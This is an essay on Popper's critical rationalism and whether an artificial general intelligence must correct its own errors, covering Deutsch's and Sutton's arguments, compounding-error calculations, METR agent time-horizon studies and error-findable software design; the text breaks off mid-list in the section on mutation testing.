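# Popperian criticism and error correction as a requirement for artificial general intelligence

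## Popper's account of how knowledge grows, and two meanings of general intelligence

Critical rationalism is the philosopher Karl Popper's view that people gain knowledge by guessing and then looking for mistakes in their guesses. He held that collecting evidence never proves a theory or even makes it probable. Popper (1902–1994) developed this view mainly for science. Since 2011 the physicist David Deutsch, a founder of the theory of quantum computing, has applied it to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with a person's general ability to think. He and his followers hold that such a machine must be able to find and correct errors in its own ideas, and that much AI research rests on a mistaken theory of where knowledge comes from. Judging that claim requires care with the term "general intelligence", because the two sides often mean different things by it.

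### Induction and Popper's reply

David Hume argued in 1739 that no reasoning supports induction, the step from observing the same thing in many cases to concluding that it always holds. Most people suppose that knowledge of general laws comes from this step. In *The Problem of Induction*, Henderson explains the argument with Hume's own example of bread. All the bread a person has eaten so far has nourished her, so she expects the next loaf to do the same. Logic alone cannot support this expectation, because a loaf that poisons her involves no contradiction. Experience cannot support it either, because every argument from experience assumes that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, which is what the argument needs to prove. Hume concluded that people expect the future to resemble the past out of habit.

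Popper accepted this and argued that adding a "principle of induction" to justify the step from cases to laws would not help. In *The Problem of Induction*, the opening of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper (1959) pointed out that such a principle would itself be a universal statement. Experience could support it only through a second, higher-order principle, which would need a third, and so on without end. In his view, retreating from "true" to "probable" does not help either, since the claim that past cases make a law probable needs the same kind of justification.

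Popper's solution was to deny that science needs induction. No number of white swans can prove that all swans are white, but one black swan can refute it. So a scientist can start from a conjecture, a proposed answer to a problem, then deduce predictions from it and test them. A failed prediction refutes the conjecture. Popper called a theory that survives severe tests "corroborated", which means that nobody has refuted it yet and does not imply that it will pass the next test. A conjecture's origin does not affect its standing. Popper thought that there was no logical method for having new ideas, and he left the question of how people have them to psychology.

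Refutations are open to doubt too. A black swan refutes the law that all swans are white only if it really is black and a swan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Karl Popper* explains that, in Popper's view, scientists accept such observation reports by agreement, much as a jury agrees on a verdict, and may reconsider them later. This is fallibilism, the view that any idea may be wrong, including the standards by which people judge ideas.

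A person about to cross a bridge wants a reason to think that it will hold today, and a record of past tests does not seem to give her one if nothing follows from it about the future. *Falsificationism and the Pragmatic Problem of Induction* (2020) says that Popper's answer to this difficulty has satisfied few, but looks for a better answer within his own theory of knowledge.

The other disagreement is over probability. Popper valued theories with a lot of content, and the more content a theory has, the less likely it is to be true, so he thought high probability was the wrong aim. Some of his followers go further and argue that the idea of confirming evidence is absurd. *Problems in AI, their roots in philosophy, and implications for science and society* (Velthoven and Marcus, 2024) repeats an argument by the podcaster Brett Hall. "All swans are white" is logically equivalent to "all non-white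 things are non-swans", so if a white swan makes the statement more probable, a red pen must do so as well, because it is a non-white non-swan. This result is odd, but it is far from refuting the idea of confirmation. A defender of probabilities can accept it, because the world holds vastly more non-white things than swans, so the pen supports the statement by an amount too small to notice.

### The four steps, and a lamp that does not light

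Popper (1966), in *Objective Knowledge*, a collection that appeared in 1972, condensed his account into a schema:

P1 → TT → EE → P2

In Popper's schema, P1 is a problem, TT is a tentative theory offered to solve it, EE is the attempt to eliminate errors from that theory, and P2 is the new problem that emerges from the attempt. Popper advised proposing several rival theories for the same problem and criticising each of them. He also suggested the distance between P1 and P2 as a rough measure of progress. If the new problem turns out to be the old one in a different form, the theory has only shifted the difficulty.

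For example, a desk lamp stays dark when its owner presses the switch. This is the first problem, P1. She first guesses that there is a power cut, but the refrigerator is still running. Her brother suggests that the lamp just doesn't work some days. This fits anything the lamp might do, so no test could count against it, and she rejects it for that reason alone. The third guess is a burnt-out bulb, which predicts that the lamp will light with a new one. She fits a new bulb and the lamp stays dark. After some further checks, she opens the switch, finds a scorched contact and cleans it, and the lamp lights. She now has a new problem, P2, which is to find out what scorched the contact. Nobody had reason to ask that before, and the answer may matter more than the lamp did, since the cause could be a loose wire, which can start a fire.

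An experiment refuted only one of her three guesses. Criticism in Popper's sense is any attempt to find an error in an idea, and much of it needs no experiment. He listed four ways of testing a theory: checking whether its consequences contradict one another, whether its logical form lets it rule anything out (the brother's theory does not), whether it would be an advance on its rivals, and whether its predictions come true. Only the last requires observation. In a later lecture, *Epistemology Without a Knowing Subject*, Popper (1968) described error elimination as critical discussion or experimental tests, and criticism in general as the search for contradictions and their removal. A contradiction may be within the theory or between the theory and something else that people accept, such as the fact that the refrigerator is humming.

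A criticism can also be mistaken. The brother may object that the refrigerator runs on a separate circuit, which would revive the power-cut theory in a narrower form. Popper expected and accepted such mistakes. He wanted critics to use the full strength of classical logic, and he trusted counter-criticism to correct them when they went too far.

He also meant the schema to cover living things. A species faces a problem of survival, its variants are tentative solutions, and death removes the bad ones without any organism criticising anything. According to Popper, human language let people put a theory into words outside their own bodies, attack it there, and let it die in their place. He even wrote that "our powers of reasoning are nothing but powers of critical argument". Natural selection corrects a species' errors from outside, while a scientist looks for her own. This difference matters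 for machines because people who agree that a machine's errors need correcting may still disagree about whether the machine has to do the correcting.

This account does not limit knowledge to human beings. In the same lecture, Popper imagined a book of logarithms that a computer had calculated and printed and that nobody ever read. He still counted its contents as objective knowledge, because someone could in principle understand them.

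### Which assumption is at fault

It is tempting to say that the dark lamp with its new bulb refuted the bulb theory. It did so only with help. Let T be the theory that the old bulb is the only thing wrong with the lamp. T alone implies nothing about what will happen with a new bulb. The owner also assumed that the new bulb works (A1), that she screwed it in properly (A2) and that the wall socket is live (A3). Her reasoning was:

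- If T, A1, A2 and A3 are all true, the lamp lights.
- The lamp does not light.
- Therefore at least one of T, A1, A2 and A3 is false.

The experiment excludes only one of the sixteen ways of marking four statements true or false, and logic alone cannot narrow down the other fifteen. To do that, she tries the new bulb in a ceiling fitting, where it lights, and plugs a radio into the wall socket, where it plays. Each check relies on further assumptions, such as that the radio is not running on batteries.

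The French physicist Pierre Duhem described this predicament at the start of the twentieth century, and philosophers now call it the Duhem–Quine problem. Duhem confined it to physics, but in 1951 W. V. O. Quine extended it to all knowledge. He compared a person's beliefs to a web that touches experience only at its edges. When experience conflicts with the web, she can restore the fit by changing almost any part of it, even the laws of logic. Quine thought that in practice people change as little as they can, starting with the beliefs they care least about, but he did not claim that they find the false belief this way. Popper, by contrast, warned that a person who answers an objection by switching to a weaker logic may undermine criticism altogether.

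The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* describes the standard example, which comes from astronomy. Newton's mechanics gave the wrong orbit for Uranus. Astronomers kept the mechanics and gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets, which led them in 1846 to Neptune, close to where Adams and Leverrier had calculated it would be. When they found a similar discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, they again kept the mechanics and proposed another planet, Vulcan, between Mercury and the sun, but Vulcan did not exist. Mercury's orbit remained unexplained until Einstein replaced Newton's theory of gravity.

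Popper replied that criticism always proceeds piecemeal. A critic takes some "background knowledge" for granted while she tests the rest, and questions the background when she suspects that the trouble lies there. She can never be certain that she has blamed the right thing, but repeated tests usually show where the fault is. This seems right for lamps but is less reassuring for large theories. The philosopher Imre Lakatos argued that if the Berlin astronomers had looked for Neptune and seen nothing, they would have kept Newton's theory and blamed the atmosphere, or a belt of asteroids hiding the planet. Popper came to accept that changing the surrounding assumptions is a normal part of science, and objected only to changes whose sole purpose is to save a theory from refutation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Popper calls this arguably a substantial retraction.

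Popper's account survives the problem, but error correction now has to be divided into separate tasks. Spotting a contradiction can be enough to show that something is wrong. Working out what is wrong takes further guesses and tests, and there is no fixed procedure for it. A mind or a program could therefore be good at detecting errors but poor at identifying their source.

### How the idea reached AI

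Deutsch made the connection in 2011, in a chapter of his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, and again in 2012 in "Creative Blocks", an essay for the magazine Aeon. Gizmodo's news report on the essay, *Will philosophy unlock the puzzle that is artificial intelligence?*, identified two main claims in it, that the laws of physics imply that artificial intelligence is possible and that a breakthrough in philosophy has to come first. In the Oxford Martin School's version of the essay (2012), Deutsch wrote that nobody was any better at programming an AGI than Alan Turing would have been in 1950. He also complained that the field had been called simply AI until people applied that name to game-playing programs, search engines and chatbots, and those who still wanted the original goal had to add a G for "general".

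The missing philosophy concerns the step that Popper had set aside. According to Velthoven and Marcus, Deutsch's open questions are how people come up with explanations and how they criticise them. Popper's schema is therefore not a design for a machine, because it includes a step for guessing but does not explain how guesses are produced. Deutsch's complaint is that nobody else has explained this either.

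Deutsch (2019) returned to the subject in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, an essay in a collection on AI. The collection's editor remarked that several of the other contributors would think it dangerous to give an AGI as much freedom to conjecture as Deutsch wanted. By then much of the discussion had moved online, mostly to podcasts and blogs, such as Hall's podcast TokCast, among people who call themselves critical rationalists. Another podcast devoted an episode, *Deutsch's "Creative Blocks": A Decade Later*, to how much of the 2012 essay still held up. Reading the essay had led one of the speakers to return to university for a master's degree in AI. The group is small, and Velthoven and Marcus, who are sympathetic to it, concede that Popper's ideas have had remarkably little success in academia.

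### Two meanings of AGI

Whether Deutsch's remark about Turing is out of date depends on what "AGI" means. In the performance sense, an AGI is a machine that does most intellectual tasks as well as people do, however it does them. OpenAI's 2018 charter gives a definition of this kind, describing AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under such a definition, we judge a system by its results. Programs have come much closer to AGI in this sense since 2012, so the remark is out of date.

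In Deutsch's explanation sense, an AGI is a machine that can create and improve explanatory knowledge without a fixed limit. Explanatory knowledge is knowledge of why something happens, which lets us work out what would happen if things were different. The lamp's owner has it once she understands the scorched contact, because she then knows that cleaning the contact will help and that new bulbs will not. An AGI in this sense could still do badly at most paid work, as a bright child does. OpenAI's definition, but not Deutsch's, would include a machine that did most paid work very well while relying throughout on explanations that people had found for it.

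Two people can therefore agree on every fact about a program and still disagree about whether it is an AGI. In the explanation sense, error correction is a requirement almost by definition, since a machine that can improve its explanations must already have some way of finding fault with them. In the performance sense, calling it a requirement is an empirical claim about what the work takes, and a machine that did the work without correcting itself would refute it. The two senses become more similar as the performance definition covers more tasks. "Most economically valuable work" can leave out original science, and a definition that included it would require much of what Deutsch is asking for.

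## The argument that a general intelligence must correct its own errors

Most guesses are wrong at first, because there are many more ways of being wrong than of being right. Writing about imitation in 2019, Deutsch concluded from this that "any ability based on guessing must include means of correcting one's guesses". A child who watches an adult cut a groove in a piece of wood and gather dry kindling sees only a series of movements. To learn anything useful, she has to guess what the adult is trying to do and how each movement helps. If she takes the groove for decoration, her own attempts will go wrong until she notices the mistake and guesses again. Deutsch holds that people create all new knowledge in this way, and that a thinking machine would have to do the same.

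### Seven steps

Deutsch's essays of 2012 and 2019 contain the parts of a general argument, scattered among remarks on education, slavery and chess. Put in order, it has seven steps:

1. A general intelligence gets new knowledge by guessing, since nobody can put knowledge into it ready-made.
2. Most guesses are wrong at first.
3. So something must correct the guesses.
4. A general intelligence has to deal with problems that nobody foresaw, so nobody can write down in advance a test that will tell its good answers from its bad ones.
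5. So the intelligence must do the correcting itself.
6. The standards and goals by which it judges its guesses are guesses too.
7. So it must be able to criticise and change those as well.

Step 3 gives a weak requirement, that a general intelligence's errors must be corrected, possibly by something outside it. Step 5 gives a middle requirement, that a general intelligence must itself detect and correct errors in its answers and beliefs. Step 7 gives a strong requirement, that it must also be able to criticise and change its own standards, its goals and the range of hypotheses it can consider.

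The owner of the dark lamp illustrates all three requirements. If an electrician had told her each time that she was wrong, she would have met only the weak one. She met the middle one by noticing that the refrigerator was running and by trying a new bulb. She counted a repair as a success if the lamp lit, but a lamp with a loose wire behind its switch can pass that test and still start a fire. To see this, she has to criticise the test itself, which is the strong requirement.

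Deutsch argues for the strong requirement. In the Oxford Martin School's version of his 2012 essay, he quoted Popper's claim that there is "no such thing as instruction from without" and concluded that new intelligences must carry out and control their own learning. In 2019 he wrote that an AGI has "no fixed, testable criterion" for a successful output and must choose its ideas by its own methods, criteria and objectives. *The Critical Rationalist View on Artificial Intelligence*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong by a follower of Popper and Deutsch, adds that people can also criticise and change their criticisms.

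### Where the steps can be denied

Step 1 requires guessing to be the only source of knowledge, and it may not be. A pocket calculator gets its answers by deduction, and a newborn foal can stand up without having guessed anything. Deutsch can reply that mathematicians once had to guess the methods the calculator uses, and that natural selection discarded most variants among the foal's ancestors. This is a good reply, but it shows only that something corrected the errors at some time, and leaves open whether the thing that now holds the knowledge has to correct any.

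Step 2 relies on there being more wrong answers than right ones, but that makes most guesses wrong only if the guesser picks more or less blindly. An experienced mechanic's first guess about an engine noise is often right. She gained that experience by correcting earlier guesses, and it helps her less with a kind of engine she has never seen. So step 2 is most plausible for new problems.

Most of the disagreement is likely to be over step 4, which is needed to get from the weak requirement to the middle one. An unforeseen problem does not always need an unforeseen test. A proof checker, a program that confirms that each line of a mathematical proof follows from earlier lines by fixed rules, can check the proof of a theorem that nobody had thought of when the programmers wrote it. Checks for contradictions and failed predictions are similarly general. Deutsch answers, as Popper did, that there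 is no criterion of truth, especially for explanations. A proof checker cannot determine whether the axioms describe anything or whether the theorem explains what someone wanted explained. That answer seems right, but it defends step 4 only for explanations, and a fixed test can check the results of a good deal of paid intellectual work.

Even when nobody can write a test in advance, someone may be able to write one when the problem arises. A machine could propose answers for people to judge. Deutsch would say that the people are doing part of the thinking, so the machine by itself is not general. He is right almost by definition in the explanation sense of AGI. In the performance sense, whether this arrangement could do most intellectual work depends on how many people it would need and how fast they could judge the answers.

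A critic can also accept that standards are guesses (step 6) but reject step 7, on the grounds that judging one standard requires another that stays fixed in the meantime. This objection is weak, because Popper allowed critics to take background knowledge for granted for a time, and the strong requirement is only that no standard be permanently immune to criticism. The objection that people can do the revising is harder to answer. In the comments on the LessWrong post, a reader brought up AlphaZero, a program that was given only the rules of chess, Go and shogi and reached a very high level at them by playing against itself. The post's author answered that AlphaZero's programmers knew that self-play suits chess but not poetry, and that the program had not found this out for itself. This shows that somebody had to judge where the standard applied, but not that the program had to.

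### Sutton's verification principle

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from rewards, made a similar demand on engineering grounds. Sutton (2001) argued in the essay *Verification, The Key to AI* that a program can build up and maintain knowledge "only to the extent that it can verify that knowledge itself". If a program cannot tell whether it is working properly, people have to find and fix its mistakes, so the program can never outgrow what they are able to monitor and understand. He put this as the rule "Never program anything bigger than your head".

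Sutton's example was chess, for which many early programmers wrote rules about which kinds of moves to make in which kinds of positions. The more rules they added, the more the rules interfered with one another. Programs that searched ahead were more successful because they could check a move by working out where it led. But they checked only some of what they relied on. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, verified its moves by search but took its method of scoring positions from the people who had tuned it. TD-Gammon, a champion backgammon program, assessed and improved its own scoring method.

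In a note written the day before the essay, Sutton (2001) explained why such checking is hard to build. It is easy to write "there is a book on the table" into a database, but to check it a robot needs routines for looking, reaching and picking up. The routine for doing something is also separate from the verifier, the part that judges whether it worked. A robot may be good at spotting doorways but have no verifier for them. When it cannot get through something it has classed as a doorway, it does not correct its later classifications unless a person steps in. By contrast, a robot that can sit down could try to sit on whatever it has classed as a chair, measure whether it succeeded, and adjust its chair detector.

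Despite the word "verify", this is close to what Popper meant by eliminating errors, since trying to sit can refute the guess that an object is a chair. Sutton's argument also separately supports the middle requirement, because it does not depend on problems being unforeseen. Even if every problem were familiar, people could not keep up with the checking. But if volume is the only obstacle, another program could do the checking, and that would satisfy the weak requirement.

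Sutton and Deutsch disagree about where the standard of success comes from. In an earlier note, Sutton (2000) wrote that the purpose of much mental activity is to make predictions, including predictions of reward. He later went further. AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021) summarised the hypothesis he proposed with three co-authors, that maximising total reward may be enough to understand intelligence and its associated abilities. Deutsch thinks that a stream of rewards and punishments from outside would be "poison" to an AGI. The robot with the chairs can learn that a particular stool will not hold it, but it cannot ask whether sitting is a good test of what a chair is, even though people also sit on tables and walls. Improving its detector also does not give it an explanation of why some objects bear weight and others do not, which is the kind of knowledge Deutsch cares about. Sutton's principle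 therefore supports the middle requirement but not the strong one.

Large language models, programs that learn to predict the next piece of a text, are an awkward case for Sutton. He expected systems unable to verify their own knowledge to stay small and brittle, yet these models contain far more than people could enter or check item by item. Training compares each prediction with the actual text and adjusts the model when they differ, which could be seen as confirming his principle. But this tests "birds have wings", one of Sutton's examples of unverifiable knowledge, only against what people have written about birds, not against observations of birds.

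### Errors that compound

Another argument for error correction needs no theory of knowledge, only arithmetic. Suppose that a program makes a mistake at each step of a task with probability *e*, that mistakes at different steps are independent, and that a single mistake ruins the task. The program gets through one step with probability 1 − *e*, and through *n* steps with probability

(1 − *e*)^*n*

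With an error rate of 1% and 100 steps, this comes to 37%. Now suppose that the program catches and repairs a fraction *c* of its mistakes before they do any harm. The rate of mistakes that survive is *e*(1 − *c*), and the chance of success becomes

(1 − *e*(1 − *c*))^*n*

If the program catches nine mistakes in ten, its chance of finishing 100 steps rises to 90%.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) calculates how long a task a program can complete from its accuracy on each step. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, the number of steps that the program can complete with probability *s* is about ln(*s*)/ln(*p*). A program therefore has an even chance of completing 69 steps at 99% accuracy and about 690 at 99.9%. Because a gain of less than one percentage point multiplies the length by ten, progress can seem to have nearly stopped on a test of single steps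 while the length of task that programs can complete is growing fast.

The calculation with repairs assumes that the checker raises no false alarms. Real checkers sometimes reject correct work, and the "repair" then introduces a mistake. The last column below shows what happens if the same checker, which catches nine mistakes in ten, also spoils 2% of correct steps.

| Steps | No checking | Nine mistakes in ten repaired | The same, with 2% of correct steps spoiled |
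|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 81% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | practically zero |

With these numbers, checking does more harm than good if it spoils more than about one correct step in 110. When mistakes are rare, a checker checks far more correct steps than wrong ones, so it must very rarely spoil a correct one.

It also matters whether the mistakes are independent. If a false belief causes them, the program may repeat them at every step, and a checker that shares the belief will miss them all. Cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% has the same effect as catching nine mistakes in ten, and the formula is the same whether the program or a person catches them. The argument therefore shows that a long task succeeds only if few mistakes remain, but not that the program itself has to remove them.

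### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

The best-known data on long tasks come from METR, a research organisation in Berkeley that tests AI agents, which are language models that can use tools and work through a task in many steps. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) gave agents 170 tasks, mostly in software, and measured the length of each task by the time skilled people needed for it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it is predicted to succeed half the time. It measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent works. At the time of the paper, the horizon of the leading models was doubling about every seven months.

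*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2025), shows that a simple model fits these results. It assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. This is the compounding formula with human minutes in place of steps, so the 50% horizon is a half-life, like that of a radioactive substance. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The model also predicts that the horizon for 80% success is about a third of the horizon for 50%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI model then available, the predicted 80% horizon was 19 minutes, and Kwa and colleagues had measured 15.

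Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that a task consists of many parts, that failing any one of them fails the whole, and that agents "are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes". People seemed to do better, succeeding about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant failure rate, their success rate would be about 6% at 12 hours, but it was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting the parts they had got wrong. He also suggested that the results might combine people of different ability. The weaker ones fail early, so those left on long tasks fail less often, even if no individual improves.

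There were signs that the fit was not so good for agents either. A constant rate makes the 80% horizon about three times shorter than the 50% horizon, and across models Kwa and colleagues found it to be four to six times shorter. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant half-life. He now accepted a model in which the chance of success on a task of length *t* is

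exp(−(*t*/λ)^*k*)

Here λ sets the overall time scale, and *k* describes how the failure rate changes during a task. The rate stays constant if *k* is 1, falls if *k* is below 1 and rises if *k* is above 1. The estimates of *k* were about 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for people. These values are consistent with agents recovering from mistakes and people recovering better, but they don't necessarily show either.

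Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that the curve cannot support this conclusion, because it mixes tasks of different difficulty. Suppose an agent never makes a mistake in half the tasks and fails at 2% of steps in the other half. Its average failure rate is 1%, but it completes 57% of 100-step tasks, whereas the formula gives 37% for a uniform 1% rate. As tasks get longer, a larger share of the successes comes from the easy half, so the failure rate appears to fall even though it is constant within every task. Zhao simulated agents with a constant failure rate on tasks of mixed difficulty, fitted Ord's later model to the results, and got a *k* of 0.53.

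METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports repeated runs of GPT-5 on tasks near its horizon of about two and a quarter hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of these tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If all tasks of a given length were equally hard and failures were random, an agent near its horizon would succeed on all of six runs for only about one task in 64, so most of these outcomes depend on the task and not on luck.

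Zhao used this kind of agreement between runs to estimate how the failure rate changes within a task. If the rate is constant, completing a task twice in a row is as hard as completing one task of double the length. In METR's data, no model showed a falling rate. The rate seemed to rise for the five leading models in the older of METR's two public data sets. In the newer set, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. When Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people doing, none of the ten leading models showed a clear rise. The estimates assume that the first hour of a four-hour task is like a one-hour task, which nobody can check with these data. If long tasks are harder for agents for reasons other than their length, that alone could make the rate appear to rise.

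Human time may be an uneven measure of how hard a task is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks get hardly any harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, and then get steadily harder. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks than from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks. So neither Ord's 2025 claim that agents recover badly from mistakes nor the opposite claim has been proven.

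The compounding formula treats errors as slips, which an agent could avoid by checking or trying again. But an agent that fails the same task every time probably has a wrong idea about it or lacks an idea it needs. It needs a new guess, because more attempts of the same kind will not help. Popper and Deutsch had this kind of error in mind, which no value of *e* describes well.

### When errors lead to more errors

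An experimenter has to control a task's length to find out what happens within it. Sinha and colleagues gave language models a list of common five-letter words, each paired with an integer between −99 and 99. On each turn they named a word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. This requires no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even Qwen3-32B, the best model in this test, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake.

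The models' error rate also rose as they went on. This could have been because the conversation was getting longer, or because it now contained the models' own mistakes. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of the conversation. When the record contained no mistakes, the largest models were still almost perfect at turn 100. The more wrong answers the experimenters put into the record, the more new mistakes the models made. This is probably because training teaches a language model to continue a text in the same pattern, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with another. Larger models stayed more accurate in long conversations, but earlier mistakes still affected them.

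An early mistake raises the error rate of every later step, which violates the formula's assumption that errors are independent. The mistake therefore does more harm than the formula predicts, and correction is more valuable because catching the mistake also prevents later ones.

The effect disappeared in models that write out their reasoning before they answer. With this feature switched on, Qwen3 models were equally accurate at turn 100 whether the earlier answers in the record were all wrong or all right. But their reasoning did not refer to those answers. They avoided the influence of past mistakes without finding or repairing them, so this is not error correction in the sense of the middle requirement. Writing out the reasoning still helped a great deal. Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-V3, a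 large model answering directly, could not get beyond six, while GPT-5 with reasoning managed 2,176 and Claude 4 Sonnet 432.

Adding up numbers is a narrow test, and these models were from 2025. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) covers more kinds of task, with 10,664 runs across 36 combinations of model and task. The compounding formula described the decline better than a straight line or a sudden drop in 28 of them. In the other eight, strong models stayed almost perfect up to a certain length and then failed suddenly. The kind of task mattered almost as much as the model. A single error rate is therefore a fair first description of how agents fail on repetitive work, but it cannot predict these sudden failures.

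### How long the tasks have become

METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks AI models can complete, have grown from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1 at the end of 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The uncertainty has grown too, and METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. According to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, Claude Mythos Preview later completed some tasks of roughly 16 hours. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it was using.

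On Ord's original model, an increase in the time horizon from 30 seconds to 16 hours means that the failure rate per human minute has fallen nearly two-thousandfold. The horizons don't show how much of this comes from making fewer mistakes and how much from repairing more of them, but transcripts suggest that better repair may play a part. Kwa and colleagues read several dozen, including 31 failed runs by a version of GPT-4, and thought that models had become markedly better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating actions that had not worked, but that agents still struggled where they got no clear feedback.

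METR's tasks are tidier than most work because each is self-contained and a program can score the result. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that METR's time horizons therefore exaggerate what agents can do. He cites OpenAI's figures on its own research, in which the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would suggest. He uses little or no data from Anthropic, which he says has not published comparable detail, so his case rests mainly on OpenAI and Google.

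METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that models are weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

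This pattern is what we would expect from step 4 of Deutsch's argument, since progress has been fastest where somebody could set the test in advance. But much of the progress in coding and mathematics has come from reinforcement learning, which is hard to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. The gap may therefore reflect how developers have trained these models so far, and the results do not show that it is permanent.

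## Judging a program by how easily its errors can be found

Some programs are much easier to correct than others, whoever does the correcting. Popper compared systems of government in this respect. He thought that political philosophers from Plato to Marx had mostly asked who should rule. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he replaced that question with another, which Popper (1988) restated in *From the archives*, an article for The Economist. He asked how to constitute the state so that "bad rulers can be got rid of without bloodshed, without violence". He defended the vote only as the best procedure so far invented for removing a government. He did not claim that voters usually choose well, and a majority can be wrong even about whom to dismiss.

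Deutsch applies the same standard to policies as well as rulers. Thousand Nations' *Part of Every Bad Political Doctrine in History* (2011) reproduces a passage from *The Beginning of Infinity* in which he presents this standard as Popper's theory of knowledge applied to politics. He wrote that a rational political system makes it as easy as possible to detect that a leader or policy is bad, to persuade others, and to remove the leader or policy without violence. The blogger comments that democracies are very good at removing leaders but terrible at removing policies. If so, a single system can make one kind of error easy to correct and another kind hard.

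Popper also cared whether voters could tell whom to blame. He opposed proportional representation because it tends to produce coalitions, whose members can each claim that their partners left them no choice. Voters may then know that something has gone wrong without knowing who did it, so they hold nobody responsible. He offered little evidence that countries with coalitions replace bad governments less readily. But the distinction between noticing a failure and knowing where it came from also applies to software.

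Any program may be wrong, so we can judge it by how soon an error would show, how precisely someone could locate it, and how easily they could repair it without breaking something else. This version of the standard is a reconstruction from ideas that Popperian writers have used separately. Northover (2008), in *Towards a Philosophical Understanding of Agile Software Methodologies*, applies Popper's ideas about refutation and the open society to teams of programmers and their working methods, not to the programs they write. Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I*, wants an intelligent system to have parts separate enough for it to detect and correct errors locally, but does not rank programs by these three measures.

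A program can do well on all three measures without correcting anything itself, because people correct its errors. The standard therefore applies primarily to the weak requirement. It also matters for the middle requirement, since a machine that corrects its own errors has to detect, locate and repair them.

### Four properties that help

Suppose a program calculates doses of a drug at 5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. A nurse enters 150, a patient's weight in pounds, and the program treats the number as kilograms. The patient weighs 68 kilograms and should get 340 milligrams, but the program prints 750.

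If the entry box is labelled "weight in kilograms", a nurse about to enter a weight in pounds has a chance to notice the mistake. She has no such chance if the programmer assumed kilograms but never wrote it down. The program also prints a specific dose, which a pharmacist can recognise as far too high for the patient. If it printed only "a dose suitable for the patient's weight", nobody could show that it was wrong, just as no observation could count against the theory that a lamp doesn't work some days.

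How much work the repair takes depends on how the programmer arranged the code. If a single routine reads all the weights, adding a conversion there fixes every calculation that uses them. If forty calculations each read the weight separately, someone has to find and change all forty, and may well miss one. Jason (1989), in *The Role of Error in Computer Science*, describes how programmers came to divide large programs into separate blocks and to avoid commands that made a program jump from place to place, because the jumps made errors hard to find. He reports that programmers who worked this way on an IBM project for The New York Times in the late 1960s were many times faster at producing error-free code. With only one project, we can't separate the effect of the method from the programmers' skill, though Jason adds that later studies tested the claim repeatedly.

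Checks between the parts of a program help show where an error arose. Jason gives the example of a program that sets X to 2, saves a copy, squares X and then adds the copy, so that X should be 2, then 4, then 6. A programmer can write these expected values between the lines as assertions, which are statements of what should be true at that point. If she types "double X" where she meant "square X", the assertions will not catch the mistake, because twice 2 and 2 squared are both 4. But if she starts with 3, X should be 9 after that line and is 6 instead, so the assertion fails and she knows which line to look at. Without the assertion, she would see only a final answer of 9 where she expected 12, and the error could be in any of the lines.

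In the dosing program, a check that rejects weights above 300 kilograms would accept a mistaken entry of 150, but comparing the entry with the patient's weight at her last visit would probably catch it. A check is useful only if it is likely to fail when something is wrong, as Popper required of a severe test.

### Testing the tests

Alex Groce, a computer scientist at Northern Arizona University, reads Popper's *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* as a theory of software testing. On this reading, no number of correct runs should convince anyone that a program does what it is supposed to do, and a good test has a high chance of showing that it doesn't. Groce notes that when a theory about a program fails, the programmer may be able to change the program to fit the theory, which a physicist cannot do with the planets.

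Many testers already accept this. Groce is more interested in a further consequence of Popper's fallibilism, that the tests may be wrong too. A programmer can check them with mutation testing, in which a tool makes small random changes to a program and runs the tests on each altered copy, or mutant. If a mutant behaves differently from the original but passes every test, the tests cannot detect that difference.

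For example, the dosing program may use the adult dose for patients aged 12 or over. In one mutant the adult dose starts only above 12. The programmer has tests for a child of 8 and an adult of 30, and both versions pass them. According to Groce, a surviving change like this forces her to accept at least one of three claims:

- The tests are incomplete, and she should add one for a patient of exactly 12.
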